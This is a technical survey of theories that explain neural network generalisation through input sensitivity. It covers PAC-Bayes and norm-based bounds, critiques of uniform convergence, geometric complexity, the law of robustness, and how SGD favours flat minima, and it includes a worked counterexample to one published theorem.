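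### Bounds for a distribution over networks

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution over networks instead of a single one. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior distribution, such as Gaussian weights centred on zero. After training, we choose a posterior distribution, usually the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. The bound depends on the average training error of the noisy networks and on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If both distributions have variance σ² in every direction, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²) for trained weights w. This shrinks as σ grows, so a network that tolerates a lot of noise in its weights gets a better bound.

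To return from the distribution to the trained network, the noise must, with probability at least one half, change no score by more than γ/4 on any input. The bound on the gap is then

4 · √[ (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ].

Suppose that ‖w‖² is 1,000, there are 50,000 examples and δ is 0.01. If the network tolerates noise with σ = 1, the bound is 0.41. With σ = 0.1 it is 4.0, which is vacuous.

The bound therefore depends on how much noise we can prove to be harmless. In an earlier derivation, Neyshabur and colleagues used the layers' spectral norms for this step, which reintroduced the product of those norms. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the resulting bound is never tighter than their own.

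*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allows different amounts of noise in different directions of weight space. It describes the network by a sensitivity matrix A, chosen so that noise u in the weights changes no score by more than the length of Au. The best posterior puts less noise into the directions that A stretches most. A measures sensitivity to the weights rather than to the input, but both depend on how later layers amplify a change.

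Different choices of A give different bounds. Under the square root, each bound has the squared product of the layers' spectral norms, or a similar quantity, multiplied by a factor that depends on the architecture. For depth d, width h and K classes, this factor is d²h ln(dh) in the earlier bound. A diagonal A gives d²h², which is worse for wide networks. A low-rank A, which allows for only K sensitive directions per layer, gives d²K. With 20 layers, a width of 1,000 and 10 classes, the low-rank bound is about 31 times smaller than the earlier one. But if each layer has spectral norm 2, the product of the norms still contributes a factor of about a million to both bounds.

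The proof of the low-rank bound also has gaps. It replaces the change in the output with a linear approximation and ignores the approximation error. It also takes the K sensitive directions from the Jacobian at one input, but the condition has to hold for every input, and the network may be sensitive to different directions at another input. I don't think the proof establishes the claimed improvement without further assumptions. Yi and colleagues report no values for trained networks.

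Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound on MNIST in 2017 by using an optimiser to search for a posterior with a low bound. Arora and colleagues call the approach very creative but object that it gives little insight into which properties of the network are responsible.

### Tangent sensitivity

Tangent sensitivity, which Daróczy proposed in 2020, concerns the effect of the weight changes made during training, rather than the hypothetical noise in a PAC-Bayes bound. It is the norm of the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∂²f/∂x∂θ, which measures how fast the output's gradient with respect to the parameters θ changes as the input x moves.

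If it is low, two nearby inputs have similar parameter gradients. A training step that raises the "cat" score of one photograph then raises the score of a similar photograph by nearly the same amount.

In a smooth network, adding up these derivatives along the training path gives the total change in the input Jacobian. The final Jacobian norm is therefore at most the initial norm plus the product of the path's length and the highest tangent sensitivity along it. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian also jumps when a change in the weights switches a unit on or off at x, and the sum does not include these jumps.

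Tangent sensitivity also depends on the product of the layers' norms. In the chain of 20 doubling layers, the gradient with respect to one weight is the input times the other 19 weights, so each mixed derivative is 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. Daróczy found that simple measures of tangent sensitivity were correlated with the generalisation gap in fully connected ReLU networks. The inequality for the Jacobian norm does not bound this gap without a theorem showing that a low Jacobian norm implies a small gap.

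### How the measures fared in large comparisons

A vacuous bound could still rank networks correctly by their generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues tested this in 2019 with more than 10,000 convolutional networks and more than 40 measures. The spectral measures did badly, and a larger spectral bound tended to go with a smaller gap. Measures of flatness, based on how much the trained weights can change before training performance suffers, were among the best.

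This is compatible with the AlexNet results because the two experiments varied different things. Bartlett and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the labels, while Jiang and colleagues kept the true labels and changed settings such as depth, width and learning rate. An extra layer can increase the product of the norms without making the function more sensitive, and it may improve generalisation. The product can therefore detect memorisation and still misrank networks trained on true labels by how well they generalise.

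Dziugaite and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to judging measures by their average performance. A measure that always fails when width changes can still have a good average if it is right about every other setting, but it cannot explain generalisation. They therefore judged each measure by its worst result across many controlled comparisons, and by that standard none did better than a coin toss.

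### Can uniform convergence explain the gap?

Nagarajan and Kolter's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns the method of proof rather than the choice of norm. In a simplified version of one of their examples, each input has one signal coordinate, which is positive for the label +1 and negative for −1, and a million coordinates of Gaussian noise. The learner multiplies each of 1,000 training inputs by its label and adds up the results to get its weights. It then predicts a new input's label from the sign of the weighted sum of the input's coordinates.

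We can scale the coordinates so that the signal contributes 4 to the score in favour of the correct label, and the noise of a new example contributes a random amount with standard deviation 1. The classifier is then wrong on about one in 32,000 new examples. On a training example, the weights contain a copy of that example's noise, which adds another 32 to the score. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels, the contribution of 32 becomes −32, the score falls to about −28, and the classifier gets all 1,000 mirrored examples wrong.

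Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the mirrored set was as likely to be the training set as the original. A two-sided uniform bound has to limit the difference between true error and sample error for every function that training may produce, on almost every sample. The function learned from the original set has a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on the mirrored set, so the bound has to be nearly 1. Restricting the class to functions that training produces does not help, since this function is one of them. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network trained to separate two concentric spheres.

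One reply is that the example only rules out two-sided bounds. On the mirrored sample the true error is far below the sample error, and a generalisation bound only has to exclude a true error far above the sample error. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) uses this in linear regression by considering only functions that fit the sample perfectly. The classifier in the example fails on the mirrored sample, so this restriction would exclude it there.

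*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) suggests applying the uniform bound to a simpler stand-in for the trained function, then separately bounding the difference between the two. Here the stand-in could be the classifier without its noise weights. It depends only on the signal coordinate, so it belongs to a tiny class, and its true error differs from the trained classifier's by about 1 in 32,000.

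Both replies show that uniform convergence can still be part of an explanation, but neither fixes the norm-based bounds in this section. Nagarajan and Kolter also found that the weight norms of trained networks can grow so fast with the size of the training set that such bounds increase while the actual generalisation gap shrinks.

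## Average sensitivity and what it cannot guarantee

The bounds discussed so far depend on the largest sensitivity within some neighbourhood or on the norms of whole layers, while most experiments measure averages, such as geometric complexity. A theorem that bounded the generalisation gap by an average alone would connect the bounds to these experiments. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023) published such a theorem in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*. Its proof contains an error, and the theorem is false because a function with almost no average slope can memorise random labels.

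### The Poincaré inequality

If a function's outputs vary a lot across the inputs, the function must be steep somewhere. The Poincaré inequality makes this precise. A distribution of inputs satisfies it with constant ρ if, for every differentiable function u,

Var(u) ≤ ρ · E‖∇u‖².

The left side is the variance of u over random inputs. The right side contains the mean squared length of u's gradient, which is the geometric complexity when u is a network with one output. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is 1/π², or about 0.101. The function u(x) = x has variance 0.083 and slope 1 everywhere, so the inequality holds because 0.083 is less than 0.101. The same constant works for inputs spread evenly over a cube of side 1 in any number of dimensions.

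The inequality fails if the data lie in separate regions. A function that equals +1 on one region and −1 on another has variance, but its slope is zero everywhere in the data. Munn and colleagues argue that image data avoid this problem because one can usually morph one image smoothly into another. That makes the data connected, but not necessarily ρ small. If only a thin bridge joins two regions, a function can be constant on each region and change only on the bridge, where there are hardly any data, so ρ has to be large.

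### A bound based on geometric complexity

The simplest version of the theorem concerns two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with one output f(x). The margin of an example is the label times the output. Suppose that the network's geometric complexity is at most a and its mean output is at most b in size. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every such network and every threshold γ, the true error exceeds the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less by at most

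12√π · C / (γn) + 3 · √[ ln(2/δ) / 2n ], where C = b + √(aρ/δ).

For k classes, the 12 becomes 36√k. Neither the depth of the network nor its number of parameters appears in the bound. The term with the geometric complexity shrinks as 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n of the bounds in the previous sections.

Geometric complexity here means the average over the whole input distribution, which we can only estimate from a sample. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, Munn and colleagues state that the true average exceeds the sample average by at most L√(ln(2/δ)/2n). Their argument gives L² instead of L, even for a single output, and covers only a function fixed before sampling. Using the sample average to bound the average in the theorem therefore brings back the Lipschitz constant, a worst-case quantity that the theorem seemed to avoid.

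The experiments follow the pattern of those by Bartlett and colleagues on AlexNet. Munn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with true labels and with random ones, for 100,000 steps. They plotted the geometric complexity and the difference between training and test accuracy during training. The two curves rose at a similar rate for both kinds of label, and the geometric complexity no longer grew once it was divided by the margin.

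These curves don't depend on the proof, so they are still evidence of a correlation, though fairly weak evidence. Many quantities grow as a network trains, including the scale of its logits, and any two of them will look correlated over a single run. Munn and colleagues tested one architecture and do not report the bound's value for it.

### The error in the proof

The proof uses covering numbers to bound the Rademacher complexity of the set of functions that satisfy the two limits. The standard argument represents each function by its outputs on the n training inputs, which form a point in n-dimensional space. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius ε needed to cover all these points.

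Munn and colleagues cover the range of a single output instead. The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of f, so by Chebyshev's inequality the output at one random input lies between −C and C with probability at least 1 − δ. About C/ε intervals of length 2ε cover that range, and their proof then uses C/ε as the number of balls that cover the lists.

The lists can need far more balls than that. Suppose that C is 1 and that the functions can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on 1,000 inputs. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists, and any two are at least 2 apart, so a ball of radius 0.5 can cover only one list. Covering them all takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ balls, but the proof's count would be 2.

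The count is wrong even for constant functions, which have no slope. On 1,000 inputs, the constants between −1 and 1 have a Rademacher complexity of about 0.025, but the formula in the proof gives an upper bound of 0.011. Each constant's list repeats the same value 1,000 times, so the lists for two constants that differ by 0.1 are about 3.2 apart, but the proof uses a distance of 0.1.

The same step has a second gap. Chebyshev's inequality applies to one function at one random input, but the proof requires the limit to hold for every function in the class at all n inputs simultaneously. For any sample, the class contains functions that break the limit because they have a tall, very narrow spike at one of the inputs.

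### Memorising with almost no average slope

A theorem can be true even if its proof is flawed, so this one needs a direct test. The test below is an original, unpublished calculation, but it is short enough to check by hand.

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over a 10-dimensional cube of side 1, and a coin toss decides whether each label is +1 or −1. We draw 1,000 training examples and build a function with a flat-topped bump at each training input. The function equals the label within distance r/2 of the input, changes linearly to 0 at distance r, and is 0 outside the bumps. We then add 0.001 everywhere so that the function predicts +1 away from the bumps.

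This function fits every training label with a margin of at least 0.999. It is wrong on new examples half the time, as any function would be when the labels are chosen by coin toss.

Its slope is 2/r on the side of a bump and 0 elsewhere. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V·rᵈ, where V is about 2.55 for d = 10. The mean squared gradient is therefore at most

n · V·rᵈ · (2/r)² = 4nV · r^(d−2).

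In one dimension this grows as the bumps get narrower, and in two dimensions it stays the same. In three or more it vanishes, because the volume of a bump shrinks faster than its squared slope grows. For the 1,000 bumps in 10 dimensions:

| Radius of the bumps | Mean squared gradient, at most | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000004 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.000000000001 | 200 |

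At a radius of 0.1, the theorem's quantity C is about 0.015 for δ = 0.05. The geometric complexity term then adds 0.0003 to the bound, and the other term adds 0.129. According to the theorem, the true error is therefore at most 0.13 for at least 95% of training sets. But the true error is 0.5 whenever no two bumps overlap, which happens for at least 87% of training sets. The version for k classes fails in the same way, with two outputs of opposite sign. The slope jumps at the edges of each bump, but rounding the edges makes the function differentiable and hardly changes the figures.

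Bubeck and Sellke made the same point in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), two years before the theorem appeared. They note that the Poincaré inequality implies almost nothing about a function that fits its training data, because the function's variance can be exponentially small. They add that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small mean squared gradient, so their own result has to use the Lipschitz constant. Munn and colleagues cite this paper, but for its connection to the Poincaré inequality.

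A brief search found no correction or reply. *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2024) still cites the bound as proved.

### Why averaging slopes is not enough

The bump function easily satisfies the Poincaré inequality because it is nearly constant. A new input has about a one in four million chance of landing in a bump, so if we measured the geometric complexity on 10,000 test inputs, we would almost certainly get exactly 0. We would also get 0 on the training inputs, because they all lie on the flat tops of the bumps.

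A useful classifier that outputs about +1 on half the cube and −1 on the other half has a variance of about 1. By the Poincaré inequality, its mean squared gradient is at least about π², or 9.9, which is roughly 100,000 times that of the bumps. The function that memorises therefore has a far lower geometric complexity than the useful classifier.

Averaging the slope over a neighbourhood of each training input does not reliably solve the problem. New inputs are typically about 0.5 away from the nearest training input. The bump takes up a ten-millionth of the volume within that distance of a training input, so the mean squared slope over that neighbourhood is 0.00004. Averaging over a smaller neighbourhood, of radius 0.1, would detect these bumps, but not bumps with wider flat tops.

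Comparing outputs across the whole gap works better. If we move a training input by 0.5 in a random direction, the output almost always changes by about 1, however narrow the bump is. The largest slope also reveals the bumps, as long as the neighbourhood is wide enough to contain their sides. Either measure has to reach the gaps between the data points. This may partly explain why, in the 2020 competition, tests that mixed pairs of images, and so moved far from the original image, predicted generalisation better than tests that made smaller changes.

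Gradient descent probably never produces a function like this one, but the theorem covers every differentiable function within its two limits. A correct theorem could instead cover a smaller class that excludes most functions that memorise.

### Gradient norms in PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound contains such a restriction, because it penalises a posterior distribution over networks for being far from the prior. *On the generalization of bayesian deep nets for multi-class classification* (2020) adds input sensitivity to a PAC-Bayes bound.

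The gradient appears in the bound because the cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. The proof has to control the average of an exponential of the difference between true loss and training loss, taken over networks from the prior and over random samples. Most PAC-Bayes proofs assume a bounded loss, which puts an upper limit on this average. The 2020 paper instead uses the log-Sobolev inequality to bound the logarithm of the average by the expected squared norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. This inequality is related to the Poincaré inequality but stronger, since it controls exponentials as well as variances.

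A bound of this kind still holds for functions with bumps, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence accounts for the memorising. We have to choose the prior before seeing the labels, so on average it gives a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the functions that fit 1,000 coin-toss labels. A posterior made up of such functions typically has a divergence from the prior of at least about 693 (1,000 · ln 2). The usual bound for error rates adds about √(KL/2n) to the training error. Here that term is 0.59, which is larger than the actual gap of 0.5 between training and test error.

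A small gradient therefore helps such a bound but cannot make it small without a low divergence.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke restrict the class by its number of parameters. Under their law of robustness, a network with too few parameters can fit noisy labels only if it is very sensitive to its input.

The setting is regression, with labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the part of the labels' variance that the inputs cannot predict, so no function has a lower mean squared error on new data. A function fits below the noise level if its mean squared error on the training set is at most σ² − ε, which means that it has memorised some of the noise. For n examples, d-dimensional inputs and a class with p parameters, every function that does this has, with high probability, a Lipschitz constant of at least about

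(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Fitting the noise at all takes roughly n parameters. Doing so with a moderate Lipschitz constant takes roughly nd, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or 154 million.

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that every function with a limited Lipschitz constant stays very close to its mean. If the constant is L, the output differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most

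2 · exp(−d·t² / 2cL²),

where c is a property of the distribution. For Gaussian inputs scaled to a typical length of 1, c is 1. With 3,072 dimensions and L = 1, the output then differs from its mean by 0.1 or more for fewer than one input in two million. The Poincaré inequality and Chebyshev's inequality together only limit this to one input in 30.

To derive the formula, suppose that the labels are coin tosses of +1 and −1, and consider one function with Lipschitz constant L. At least one of the two labels differs from the function's mean by at least 1. The function therefore takes that value at a random input with a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²), again leaving out constants. About half of the n examples have that label, so the function fits them all with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²). If the class contains N functions, the probability that any of them fits the examples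 is at most about N e^(−nd/L²). A fit is therefore unlikely unless L² is at least about nd/ln N. A class with p parameters of limited size behaves like a finite list for which ln N is roughly proportional to p, so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

Bubeck and Sellke show that the law of robustness requires parameters of limited size. Without this limit, a single parameter with enough digits can select one of an enormous number of functions, as a does in sign(sin(ax)). They construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of the random labels with a moderate Lipschitz constant. The limit seems almost unnecessary for two-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law for these networks without it, up to one logarithmic factor, if their activation function is piecewise linear, like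 ReLU.

### A low Lipschitz constant is not enough either

Bubeck and Sellke also use bumps to show that their formula is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, so each training input can have a bump of radius 1. The resulting function fits any labels, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d. Specifying the function takes d + 1 numbers per example, or n(d + 1) in total.

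A network with more than about nd parameters can therefore memorise random labels and still have a low Lipschitz constant, because data points in high dimensions are so far apart that the network's output can change gradually between them and still fit every label. We cannot use the law to predict how well such a network generalises.

The corresponding generalisation bound shows how sensitivity and the number of parameters work together. For N functions with Lipschitz constant L, the gap is at most of order

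L · √[ c · ln N / (nd) ],

plus terms that do not depend on the class. Compared with the counting formula for a finite list of candidates, this is smaller by a factor of about √d/L. For the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters, the counting formula gave 19. With L = 1, c = 1 and no further constant, the new formula gives 0.49.

This improvement disappears once the constants are included. Bubeck and Sellke's proof for finite classes has a factor of 10,000 under the square root, which would turn 0.49 into 49. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, works out explicit constants for the law but does not try to make them small. With these constants, the Inception network would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 0.01 to fit the noise completely, and practically any trained classifier meets that requirement. The law describes how quantities scale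 but gives no useful numerical guarantee for such a network. The generalisation bound is also a two-sided uniform-convergence bound, so it is open to Nagarajan and Kolter's objection.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Adversarially trained networks went from about 10% to 90% accuracy on perturbed digits at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the digits have between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, the law suggests that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed, while the classical rule of one parameter per example suggests 60,000. The law comes closer, but its estimate depends on an effective dimension that can be chosen quite freely, and most of the improvement happened well below the predicted range.

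Having enough parameters does not guarantee low sensitivity. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which keep a random first layer and train only the last one. These models remained sensitive no matter how many parameters they had.

### Weaker assumptions about the data

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry, so several papers have tried to avoid assuming it. *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* describes the Poincaré inequality as the assumption behind the law of robustness, but isoperimetry is a stronger condition. Under the Poincaré inequality alone, Bubeck and Sellke's method gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order n√d/p. For the Inception network on CIFAR-10, this is 1.7, compared with 9.7 under isoperimetry, ignoring constant factors.

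Peter recovers the full √(nd/p) by assuming that the probability of an output far from the mean falls exponentially with the distance, which already follows from the Poincaré inequality. But the result also requires the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor to be at most 61 times the number of examples. The logarithmic factor is at least 3.9, so the limit is at most about 16 parameters per example, fewer than the Inception network's 33. Peter also proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable.

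Without any such condition, the law is much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) shows that for arbitrary data in a bounded region, fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). If n points fill a d-dimensional region of size 1, neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart, and a function that fits noise must change over that distance. With 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 2.9 in 10 dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions, which places practically no restriction on the function.

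A correct theorem of this kind can also use an average if it restricts the class of functions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) studies classifiers and replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. According to Peter's summary, if a classifier fits n examples and comes from a finite class of N classifiers, with ln N ≥ n, this average distance is at most of order ln N/(n√d). The narrow bumps have a large average distance, since most inputs are far from any bump. The theorem allows this because a class containing a bump function for every possible training set is extremely large.

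### From fitting noise to robust generalisation

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalisation, which is how well a network resists adversarial changes to new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two through the robust error, which is the largest squared error an adversary can cause by moving an input by at most a distance R.

Suppose the noise level is 0.25 and the network has a training error of 0.09, so its typical error on a training example is 0.3. An adversary can change the output by at most L·R. If L·R is 0.1, the robust training error is at most (0.3 + 0.1)², or 0.16. The robust error on new data is at least 0.25, because no network can predict the noise. The gap between the two robust errors is therefore at least 0.09.

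A network that has memorised noise and still has low sensitivity thus appears more robust on its training data than it is. More and colleagues then bound this difference between apparent and actual robustness from above by the Rademacher complexity of functions with Lipschitz constant L. The two bounds are consistent only if L is of order n^(1/d), as in the result by Wu, Huang and Zhang.

When More and colleagues consider only functions with a small robust error, they find that the required L depends on the distance R. In the example, as n grows, their formula approaches 0.2/R instead of growing like n^(1/d). They suggest that perturbations matter more once we look only at the functions that training might reach.

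The change more likely comes from the proof. Once L·R reaches 0.2, the robust training error may be as high as the noise level, so the proof no longer guarantees a difference between training data and new data. But these functions still satisfy the theorem's conditions if we set R to 0, and then the required L is again of order n^(1/d). A larger R therefore weakens what the proof can show, but doesn't make it easier to fit noise with low sensitivity.

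The number of parameters does not appear in either result. More and colleagues note that it appears only under a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry.

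## Why training tends to find functions of low sensitivity

Many functions fit the same training data, and some are far more sensitive to their input than the data require. Low sensitivity can help explain generalisation only if training favours the less sensitive functions. Gradient descent may be biased towards them, or the architecture may produce them for so many settings of the weights that almost any search would find one.

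### From weights to inputs

Gradient descent changes a network's weights, so explaining its effect on input sensitivity requires a link between weights and inputs. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) finds one in the first layer, where the network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. Changing x by a small amount δ changes the product by W₁δ. Adding W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁ while keeping x fixed has the same effect. A network whose output hardly responds to small changes in its weights therefore can't respond strongly to small changes in its input, unless W₁ is large or x is small.

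To get the exact inequality, let g be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the entries of W₁x. The gradient with respect to W₁ is gxᵀ, whose Frobenius norm is ‖g‖ · ‖x‖. The gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀg, whose length is at most ‖g‖ times the spectral norm of W₁. Therefore

‖input gradient‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖gradient with respect to W₁‖.

In the small network f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the first-layer weight matrix W₁ has spectral norm 2. At the point (1, 0), the gradient g of f with respect to the hidden pre-activations is (3, 0). The gradient with respect to W₁ therefore has norm 3, and the input gradient has length at most 2 × 3 = 6. Its actual length is about 4.24.

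Flatness limits the gradients with respect to the weights. Suppose that training minimises half the average squared error. The second derivatives of this loss contain the products of the output's slopes, plus a term proportional to the remaining error. At zero training error only the products are left, and the curvatures in all directions of weight space add up to the average squared length of the weight gradient. For a network with one output, this gives

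geometric complexity ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖xᵢ‖²) · total curvature.

The small network fits its two data points exactly if their labels are 3 and 1. Its total curvature is 6, so the limit on its geometric complexity is 24, and the actual value is 10.

However, a sharp minimum can belong to an insensitive function. Multiplying the small network's first-layer weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the total curvature from 6 to about 100.

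The inequality would also be of little use if the norm of W₁ grew without limit during training. Ma and Ying measured this norm in a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. It rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in the first 20,000 steps and was 2.27 after 50,000. In ReLU networks, gradient descent with small steps nearly preserves a balance between the weights of neighbouring layers, which stops one layer from growing alone.

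### Why gradient descent settles at flat minima

Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, the step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at a minimum whose largest curvature is at most 2/η.

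However, geometric complexity depends on the sum of the curvatures, and the largest one is a poor guide to a sum over thousands of directions. Suppose the weight gradients of 50,000 training examples are at right angles to one another and each has squared length s. The loss averages over the examples, so the curvature along each gradient is only s/50,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, s could be a million without breaking the limit on curvature.

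Stochastic gradient descent is less forgiving because each step uses only a few examples. If a batch contains one example, the curvature along that example's gradient is s for that step. Ma and Ying therefore ask when the random steps keep the moments of the displacement from the minimum bounded. If the moments of order k stay bounded for batches of B examples, then for every single weight w,

average over the examples of (∂f/∂w)²ᵏ ≤ 2ᵏ · Bᵏ⁻¹ / ηᵏ.

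For k = 1 this adds nothing to the ordinary limit on curvature, and summing it over a million weights makes it a million times larger. Higher values of k weaken the dependence on the number of weights, but the resulting norms mostly reflect the largest entries of the gradient.

The condition for k = 2 implies a limit on the ordinary length. Suppose each batch has one example and the displacement is random, with mean square 1 in each of the p directions of weight space. Let S be the average squared length of the weight gradient and Q the average fourth power of that length. One step changes the expected squared displacement from p to p − 2ηS + η²Q. Stability requires this to be at most p, so Q is at most 2S/η. Q is also at least S², because the average of a square is never below the square of the average. S is therefore at most 2/η, regardless of the number of examples or weights. For batches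 of B examples, where B is much smaller than the training set, the limit is about 2B/η.

This limit falls as the learning rate rises and as the batch size shrinks. Consistent with this, Ma and Ying found that large learning rates and small batches led to smaller input gradients and smaller weight gradients, both on Fashion-MNIST and with a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10. The sizes of the two gradients were strongly correlated across the trained networks.

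The limit is loose, though. With a first-layer norm of 2.27, inputs of length 28, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 20, it allows a single output to have a geometric complexity of up to 2.6. That is a typical slope of 1.6, enough for the output to change by 45 over a distance of 28.

It also covers only the training points, where a function that memorises with narrow, flat-topped bumps has no slope at all. Ma and Ying exclude such functions by assuming that the weight gradients at the training points grow by at most a constant factor when the weights change slightly. The first-layer argument then turns a small move of the input into a small change of the weights, so the slope stays limited nearby as well. If a new input lies within a distance r of some training input, except with probability ε, they bound the expected squared error by about

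n^(1/k) · r² + ε · M²,

where M limits the size of the outputs and of the correct answers. If the data fill d dimensions, r shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so the first term falls with more data only when k is more than half of d. Like the bounds based on cells, this one needs training examples close to almost everywhere that new examples can appear.

### Training choices that lower geometric complexity

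Stability describes where training can end. Dherin and colleagues describe a pressure that acts along the way. A gradient step of size h follows a fixed direction even though the slope changes during the step, so it departs slightly from smooth descent on the loss L. It stays closer to smooth descent on a modified loss,

L + (h/4) · ‖∇L‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. For the loss θ² and h = 0.1, one step multiplies θ by 0.8. Smooth descent for the same length of time multiplies it by 0.819 on the original loss and by 0.803 on the modified one. Large steps therefore act like a penalty on steep parts of the loss surface.

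The squared gradient of the loss contains the squared weight gradients of the logits, each multiplied by the squared error in the corresponding class probability. It also contains cross terms between examples and between classes. If the cross terms are small or positive, the penalty pushes the weight gradients down. Dherin and colleagues then extend the first-layer inequality to every layer, so smaller weight gradients tend to come with smaller input gradients. The errors shrink as the network fits its training data, which weakens the penalty's effect on the weight gradients. In their 2021 paper, Dherin and colleagues expected this effect to be strongest at the beginning of training.

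Their experiments from 2022 mostly used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. As the learning rate rose from 0.005 to 0.2, geometric complexity fell and test accuracy rose. The same happened as the batch size fell from 1,024 images to 8. All these networks reached a training loss of about zero. Geometric complexity also fell when the researchers strengthened a penalty on the squared weights, on the layers' spectral norms or on the gradient of the loss. Fully connected networks on MNIST behaved the same way, as did networks trained with momentum or with the Adam optimiser.

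Some of these reductions may have little to do with the shape of the function. A penalty on the weights shrinks the logits, which lowers geometric complexity even if no prediction changes. Mislabelling up to 25% of the training images also lowered geometric complexity, whereas networks trained on random labels were found to be more sensitive. These findings may be compatible, because Dherin and colleagues measured geometric complexity at the point of highest test accuracy, which probably comes before a network trained on noisy labels has memorised the wrong ones.

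The same paper examines double descent, in which a network's test error often falls as the network gets wider, rises around the width at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths and found that geometric complexity followed the same kind of curve. Past the peak, wider networks had lower geometric complexity even though they had more parameters.

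A plot of test loss against geometric complexity showed a U shape, with the lowest loss at intermediate values. This makes sense, since a network with too little sensitivity can't separate the classes. But the curve fitted to the noisy points is a polynomial of degree six, which can bend in many ways, so I wouldn't put much weight on its exact shape.

### Sensitivity and curvature throughout training

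Training usually starts from a function with almost no sensitivity and makes it more sensitive. Dherin and colleagues found that, with standard initial weights, deep networks begin close to the zero function. To fit the labels, the function has to become steeper. If two training images are 5 apart and the outputs have to differ by 1, the slope must be at least 0.2 somewhere between them.

MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, connect this growth to a pattern in the largest curvature of the loss, called sharpness. Sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss continues to fall. To explain the rise, they assume, without proof, that under certain conditions a larger input Jacobian causes greater sharpness, and lower sharpness causes a smaller Jacobian. This assumption is meant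 to hold throughout training and for cross-entropy loss, whereas Ma and Ying's result requires squared loss and zero training error.

One part of the second-derivative matrix usually determines the matrix's largest eigenvalues. This part has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a sum with one term per layer. Each term combines the Jacobians of all later layers with the layer's derivatives with respect to its own weights, and the curvature of the loss function multiplies the whole sum. Large Jacobians in the later layers therefore tend to produce large curvature.

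MacDonald and colleagues tested this by smoothing the labels, which moves the target outputs of different classes closer together. A VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10 could then fit the targets with a smaller slope, and its Jacobian norm and sharpness both grew less.

They also state a theorem that fitting different labels forces the Jacobian to be large at the training points, unless it varies a lot near them. As stated, the theorem fails when the data lie in separate regions, as the Poincaré inequality does, because a function can change only in the empty space between those regions.

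Their generalisation bound avoids this problem because it only compares an input with a training input close to it. For a network that fits its training data exactly, the average distance between its outputs and the correct ones is at most

r · (L* + largest value of [‖J(xᵢ)‖ + Vᵢ]).

Here, with high probability, every possible input is within a distance r of some training input. L* is the Lipschitz constant of the true function, and Vᵢ is the largest variation of the Jacobian within r of training input i. For 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube of side 1 and a failure probability of 0.01, the paper's formula for r gives 0.04 in two dimensions but 1.6 in ten. If L* is 1 and the network's Jacobian norm reaches 1 at some training input, the bound in ten dimensions is at least 3.2, which is too large to be useful for outputs between 0 and 1.

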